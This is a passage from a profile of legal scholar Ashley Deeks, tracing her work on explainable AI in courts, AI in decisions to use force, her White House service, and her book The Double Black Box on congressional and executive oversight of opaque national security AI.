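Deeks next considered what judges could do about the first black box. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she argued that they should insist on explanations when an algorithm's output matters to a case. The essay appeared in *Common Law for the Age of AI*, a 2019 symposium issue of the Columbia Law Review. Common law is law that judges build up case by case, and Deeks wanted them to develop the rules for explaining AI the same way.

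Explainable AI refers to methods that help people understand why a program produced a particular result. Some describe the program as a whole, including the data its makers used and how they tested it. Others deal with one person's case, such as that of a defendant whom an algorithm rates as high risk. He could change one fact at a time, such as adding ten years to his age or removing an arrest, and see whether the rating changes. Programmers can also build a simpler model that imitates the original. Researchers had done this with a program that predicted diabetes, using a decision tree to show how much it relied on factors such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence.

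The right explanation depends on who needs it. When a federal agency bases a rule on an algorithm's prediction about a chemical's effect on health, a court has to decide whether the agency has given a satisfactory explanation for its choice. The judge might therefore want to know the algorithm's error rate and the data it used. A defendant facing a long sentence is more likely to want to know what counted against him.

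Her main example from criminal law was *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The trial judge had relied partly on a COMPAS score that put the defendant at high risk of reoffending. The defendant objected that he could not check the tool's accuracy because the company that made it treated its workings as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence but required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limitations. One justice wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Deeks thought a court could protect trade secrets by limiting who saw the information, or perhaps rely on a simpler model that imitated the original.

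She preferred court decisions to a single federal statute because judges work from concrete facts and can adjust as the technology changes. Agencies would also prepare explanations in advance if they expected judges to ask for them. This resembles the "observer effect" she had described in her work on secrecy.

The explanations may be inaccurate, because an imitation model only approximates the original and may give a different reason for the same result. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Deeks cited, had argued that when the stakes are high, people should use only models they can understand directly. Deeks wrote that such models were often less accurate, but she also cited a report that Rudin's team was building simple models that predicted crime as well as opaque ones. If simple models generally perform as well, courts have less reason to accept opaque ones.

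Deeks also wondered why judges in criminal cases had not yet demanded explanations. She suggested that the methods were too new, that trade secrets were an obstacle and that judges lacked confidence with the technology. Her proposal could apply to some national security cases, such as applications for surveillance orders or challenges to frozen assets. It would do less for someone held in a foreign war, whose case might never come before an American judge.

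### Decisions to go to war and lawyers' own tools

In *High Tech International Law*, a talk for the Virginia Journal of International Law, Deeks recalled that a paper on detention and targeting during a war had led to another, which applied machine learning to the law on whether a state may use force in the first place.

She wrote that second paper, *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), with Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex. It argued that governments would inevitably use algorithms to inform these decisions. A government might use them to assess whether another state was about to attack, where the attack would come from and what response would be proportionate. Better predictions could make its decisions more accurate, but leaders might defer too readily to a machine's advice, and a system with control over weapons might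 launch a counter-attack by itself. The paper recommended that states take precautions while they were still developing such systems. In a post on Lawfare, Deeks asked whether autonomous systems could lead states into armed conflict.

Prediction is probably harder here than in any of her earlier examples, because wars are rare. A bail algorithm can learn from hundreds of thousands of defendants, but Deeks's survey of cross-border force for *Unwilling or Unable* found only thirty-nine cases in almost two centuries. Satellites and intercepted messages provide plenty of data about what armies are doing, but few examples of what they do just before they attack.

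By 2020, private lawyers were already using software to search and compare large collections of documents. Deeks's article *High-Tech International Law*, published that year in the George Washington Law Review, considered how governments might use similar tools in international law, for instance to prepare for treaty negotiations or legal disputes. The Office of the Legal Adviser handles both, so her years there may well have suggested the topic, though this is an inference.

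She was also writing about the companies that held much of the world's personal data. In the podcast she discussed her article *Facebook Unbound* and why Congress found Facebook hard to regulate. She saw parallels with national security, where members of Congress also lacked technical knowledge and worried about holding back innovation. She did not expect Congress to regulate military or intelligence uses of AI, and thought any new rules would apply to private companies.

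### The National Security Law Center

In 2020 Deeks became the first director of Virginia's National Security Law Center. It succeeded the law school's Center for National Security Law, whose co-founder and long-time director, John Norton Moore, had retired that spring.

UVA Law reported that she wanted closer contact with students and more attention to national security in the age of big data. She held up as a model a course that her colleague Thomas Nachbar taught with experts in computer science and public policy. Its students had worked on real problems for the Defense Department and presented their research at the Pentagon. The center was also tentatively planning a series of talks on cybersecurity.

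Deeks had already urged law students in the podcast to learn what machine learning and predictive algorithms are. She expected that lawyers would often need to sit beside computer scientists and help write code that complied with the law. She hoped to offer a machine learning boot camp for professors and students at the new center every summer.

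## The White House, the return to Virginia and the book, 2021–2026

### Two posts in one job

In January 2021 President-elect Joe Biden's transition team named Deeks among 21 new members of the Office of the White House Counsel. Her role was associate counsel and deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign, defence and intelligence policy across agencies. She remained on the University of Virginia School of Law faculty while on leave. The Miller Center's notice about her later book, *The Double Black Box*, also lists her as a special assistant to the president, a rank common among senior White House staff.

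One person can hold both legal posts because the work overlaps. The White House counsel advises the president and his staff on legal questions of every kind, while the NSC's lawyers handle national security and work alongside the officials who make policy on it. After her return, Deeks told UVA Law in an interview that some documents she helped produce went to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, to inform his policy advice to the president. Others went to Dana Remus, then the White House counsel, to inform her legal advice.

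Deeks usually relied on agency lawyers for legal answers rather than working them out herself. When a problem came up, she and her colleagues met with the chief lawyers of the agencies concerned to find out which courses of action they thought the law allowed. Restoring this interagency legal process was a priority in January 2021 because, as she understood it, it "had fallen by the wayside" under the previous administration. Her account was second-hand and came from a member of the incoming administration, and she gave no examples of what had gone wrong without the process.

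She gave one unclassified example of how it helped. The secretary of defense was considering whether to require the armed forces to take a vaccine that regulators had authorised only for emergency use. Deeks had not known that there was law on this question, but lawyers at the Defense Department knew because the issue had come up twenty years earlier with anthrax vaccines. She said an NSC lawyer needs to spot legal issues and know whom to call about them. The result may be a compromise between agencies, but it has to be clear enough that they know how to carry it out.

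Most of what she worked on at the White House is not public, and there is no public evidence that she handled AI policy there. She did not mention AI in the interview, and none of her published biographies list it among her White House duties. In her webinar for UVA Law alumni in about December 2022, she said she was speaking in a personal capacity and not relying on anything she had done in government.

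### Treaties, machines and the start of wars

Deeks returned to Virginia after 17 months, which puts her departure from the White House in about June 2022. By March 2023 she was the Class of 1948 Professor of Scholarly Research in Law and was writing a book about AI in national security. Her list of nontraditional checks now included government lawyers. She said in the webinar that when agencies' lawyers argue over a secret plan, they sharpen the government's legal reasoning and help it stay within the law.

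Her first substantial publication on AI after her return was about treaties. In early 2023, in the Lieber Institute's *The Hurdles to International Regulation of AI Tools*, she disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons that supporters of a new agreement on military AI often make. The United States and the Soviet Union had limited those weapons even while they were enemies. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, a longer piece published that March, Deeks (2023) argued that hostile cyber operations were a better guide to what states would do.

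Governments build nuclear weapons, which are hard to make, have little civilian use and can be counted by inspectors. AI differs on all these points. Private companies develop much of it, the same model may serve a hospital and an air force, and anyone with a copy of a program can make another. Cyber tools share most of these features, and states have made only modest progress in regulating them. States broadly agree that existing international law applies to cyber operations but still argue about how, and they have adopted some vague, non-binding norms.

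Deeks expected AI to follow the same course unless there was an international crisis. Close allies would work out more specific rules among themselves, often in private, and individual governments would announce their own policies. Governments would respond to an adversary's misuse of AI with sanctions, criminal charges, espionage and covert action. In the webinar she had suggested the more unusual response of leaking the code of a captured autonomous weapon.

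She also returned to the danger, which she had raised with Lubell and Murray in 2018, that a machine might launch a counter-attack by itself. In *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, she considered conflicts so fast that governments might rely on AI to decide within seconds whether to use force. Presidents have long claimed authority to repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress to declare war. If a president hands that authority to a machine, a war could begin without a new decision by any elected official. According to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns*, Deeks urged Congress to pass legislation providing for strong oversight of such systems.

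### When everyone agrees

In *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2024) used the term "frictionless government" for periods when both parties, both houses of Congress and the president overwhelmingly agree on a set of policies. They argued that such agreement is dangerous because the opposition stops asking hard questions, Congress stops checking the president, and agencies stop challenging one another. In a related piece for Just Security, which the Miller Center excerpts, they warned that groupthink could then lead officials to escalate a conflict or unlawfully target people at home whom they associate with a foreign enemy.

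The article's historical cases are the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, the conduct of the Vietnam War and the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Only one member of Congress voted against the 2001 authorisation to use force. The article then discusses US policy on China and on Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Deeks was still at the NSC when that invasion began in February 2022, so she was partly examining the record of an administration she had served.

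Many people now regard the three older cases as failures. They illustrate what can go wrong, but not how often broad agreement produces a bad policy. As a remedy, Deeks and Eichensehr wanted Congress and the executive to recognise the danger early and impose some friction on themselves, but officials who share a consensus are poorly placed to notice the danger. That makes their other suggestion more important, which is that companies, foreign governments, and states and localities can object from outside, since they may not share Washington's view.

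### The argument of *The Double Black Box*

Oxford University Press published *The Double Black Box* in 2025. In it Deeks combines her work on secrecy with her work on military algorithms. Its main claim, which she had been making under the same phrase since 2018, is that opaque AI makes secret decisions even harder to oversee. She is most concerned with high-risk tools, chiefly those that can kill people or lead to their detention.

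If an air strike hits the wrong building, a congressional committee can already ask who approved the strike and on what intelligence. If AI helped to choose the target, the committee also needs to find out how much the system did by itself and why it failed. Patel's (2025) review for Lawfare, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, drew attention to a further problem in Deeks's account: Congress may not know AI was involved, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers have a similar difficulty when they try to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it.

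Autonomous cyber operations are the book's case study. Deeks expected autonomy to arrive first in this field, because defenders may have to respond to an attack faster than a person can. Two autonomous systems could provoke each other, much as automated trading programs can drive a sudden market crash. Congress has required notice of some cyber operations within 48 hours, but an exchange between machines might become an armed conflict before then.

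AI may also weaken the process that Deeks helped to run at the NSC. Agencies restrain one another partly by disputing each other's facts and legal claims, which is harder if only some of them understand the technology. Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) discussed this on a Lawfare podcast episode, also called *The Double Black Box*. Deeks suggested that the Defense Department and the CIA would gain power while the State, Justice and Treasury departments lost it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, doubted this because State and Treasury also do much analysis that AI could help with. Deeks replied that the military and intelligence agencies had thought about AI for longer and were likely to adopt the riskier tools sooner, but she called her view a hypothesis and said she had no direct evidence for it.

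### Her proposals

Deeks looked for reforms that people could support whatever they thought of a particular weapon or surveillance program. She thinks people can agree more easily on public law values such as legality and accountability than on whether the government should build a given tool. Most of her proposals therefore concern procedure, and most copy something that already exists.

The main one is a framework statute, a law that sets general rules for a field without trying to settle every case. It would work much like the covert action statute:

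1. National security agencies and their lawyers consider a proposed high-risk use of AI and make a recommendation.
2. The president personally decides whether to approve it.
3. The president notifies Congress and keeps it informed.
4. Members of Congress question officials about the results and can cut off money if the system performs badly.

This would stop an agency from deploying such a system on its own authority and would give Congress a named person to hold responsible. Deeks also wants Congress to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, to require notice of certain other AI decisions, and to create a joint committee on the subject. She had told the alumni in 2022 that a very detailed statute would soon be out of date.

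For the executive branch, she now asks for "radical transparency" about how agencies intend to use AI, extending her earlier proposal that the military explain its algorithms in public. She also suggests an expert board with access to classified information, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. She argues that lawyers should be involved before engineers start building a system. She doubted that this was happening, in part because agencies buy many of their tools from private companies.

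Allies could add some pressure, as they had over rendition, because those that fight alongside the United States or share intelligence with it need to know how its AI systems work. Deeks also thought caution might have a commercial benefit, since foreign governments choosing between American and Chinese systems might prefer the more thoroughly tested ones.

### Could the checks work?

Rozenshtein suggested to Deeks that a president's signature and a congressional hearing may open the secret operation to scrutiny but do nothing to explain the AI. Deeks agreed that they probably would not explain it directly. She thought they could still give officials a reason to buy systems that can offer some explanation, as she had expected judges to do. Congress could also suspend a system until it reached a set level of accuracy. This power seems more useful, since legislators can judge a record of errors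 without knowing how the system made them, although they would rely on the military to report those errors.

Deeks welcomed the prospect that better technical methods might make AI easier to explain, but thought much of her argument would still hold. As she understood it, explainable systems were still less effective, and she added that a system may make up a plausible reason. When Rozenshtein observed that people do this too, she answered that Congress can at least call a cabinet secretary to testify and keep asking questions.

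Patel, who co-directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that the covert action model would fit. A president can approve a covert action as a separate operation, but a battlefield command system may produce results day and night, so Congress would have to decide which of them it wanted to hear about. Patel also asked whether members and their staff had the expertise to evaluate what they received. Deeks had already described Congress as short of resources and politically divided, though her joint committee might build up some expertise. Her focus on high-risk tools also narrows the problem, although a general intelligence system could contribute to hundreds of decisions to detain or attack people. The model works better for deciding whether to deploy a system than for supervising its daily use.

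On transparency, Patel feared that agencies would publish boilerplate. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required them to keep inventories of "high impact" AI systems, and she wanted them to release unclassified summaries. She cited the special court that approves intelligence surveillance. After Congress required a review, the government published some of that court's opinions with parts blacked out. Deeks thought the court's judges knew enough about surveillance to ask good questions about AI, but Patel thought Congress should require the government to disclose a system's training data and error rates. Patel's approach is safer because it would not depend on a judge thinking to ask for that information.

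Another objection is that AI might obey the law better than soldiers do. Rozenshtein compared military AI to self-driving cars, which he said were already much safer than human drivers, and suggested that a model trained on enough examples of lawful targeting could keep improving. Deeks considered this reasonable, since a machine does not get tired or see its friends killed. But she doubted that programmers could easily turn the law into code, and described an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drivers. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether to allow for the weather.

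The experiment is only a partial answer to Rozenshtein, because the programmers were writing rules and he had in mind a system that learns from examples. But someone would still have to label each example as lawful or unlawful, and lawyers disagree about that far more than about a speed limit. Deeks thought armies might have more confidence in an autonomous weapon if they confined it to an area with no civilians.

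Patel was also sceptical that technology companies would act as a check, because AI firms were urging the government to adopt their products and warning it against regulation. Deeks accepts in the book that companies can make the double black box worse, for instance by misrepresenting how reliable their systems are. But in the webinar she had mentioned that Google chose not to renew a Defense Department contract called Project Maven because it worried that the military would use its work for targeted killing. A 2026 dispute between the government and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons gave both of them some support. Anthropic objected to a military use of its product, but President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

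Rozenshtein doubted that Congress would slow down while both parties saw AI as a race with China. Deeks cited her work on frictionless government and conceded that he might well be right. This is the strongest reason to doubt her main proposal, because the framework statute needs a majority in Congress to pass. Her other checks don't need new legislation, but none of them could require a president's approval.

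Her assumption about the technology has held up less well. In 2022 she assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason about as well as people across most tasks, would not arrive within ten years, "if ever". If it did, she said, all bets were off. By 2025 she thought that such systems would probably make the same problem larger, and that allies, whistleblowers inside companies and a framework statute would still be useful. Rozenshtein went further and thought her analysis became more relevant as AI grew more capable. The revised view is more convincing, because officials can hand over more decisions to a system that can do more kinds of work.

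Patel ended the review by asking for bolder reforms, even ones that might be out of reach for now. Nine days before it appeared, Deeks had told Rozenshtein that she was cautious because she wanted to write a book with "some traction in reality".

### Vice dean and the 2026 lecture

Deeks became vice dean of the law school in July 2025 and kept her chair. That November she discussed *The Double Black Box* with Eichensehr, by then a professor at Harvard, at a Berkman Klein Center event.

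In March 2026 Deeks gave a lecture by video to the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. Handrinos (2026) reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that she again recommended a statute requiring the president to approve high-risk uses of AI. She called Congress and the courts reactive, and said of the other checks that "none of them is perfect". She acknowledged that the United States and its allies would need AI's speed in cyber operations, but warned that a clash between automated tools could escalate into a full conflict "almost accidentally". Handrinos does not mention the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had come to a head a month earlier.

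Deeks remained doubtful about international agreements and expected more from oversight at home. She wanted the public to tell the government which national security AI tools it supported and which it wanted officials to avoid. She predicted that Congress would continue to take small steps on oversight unless a major crisis led to larger ones.
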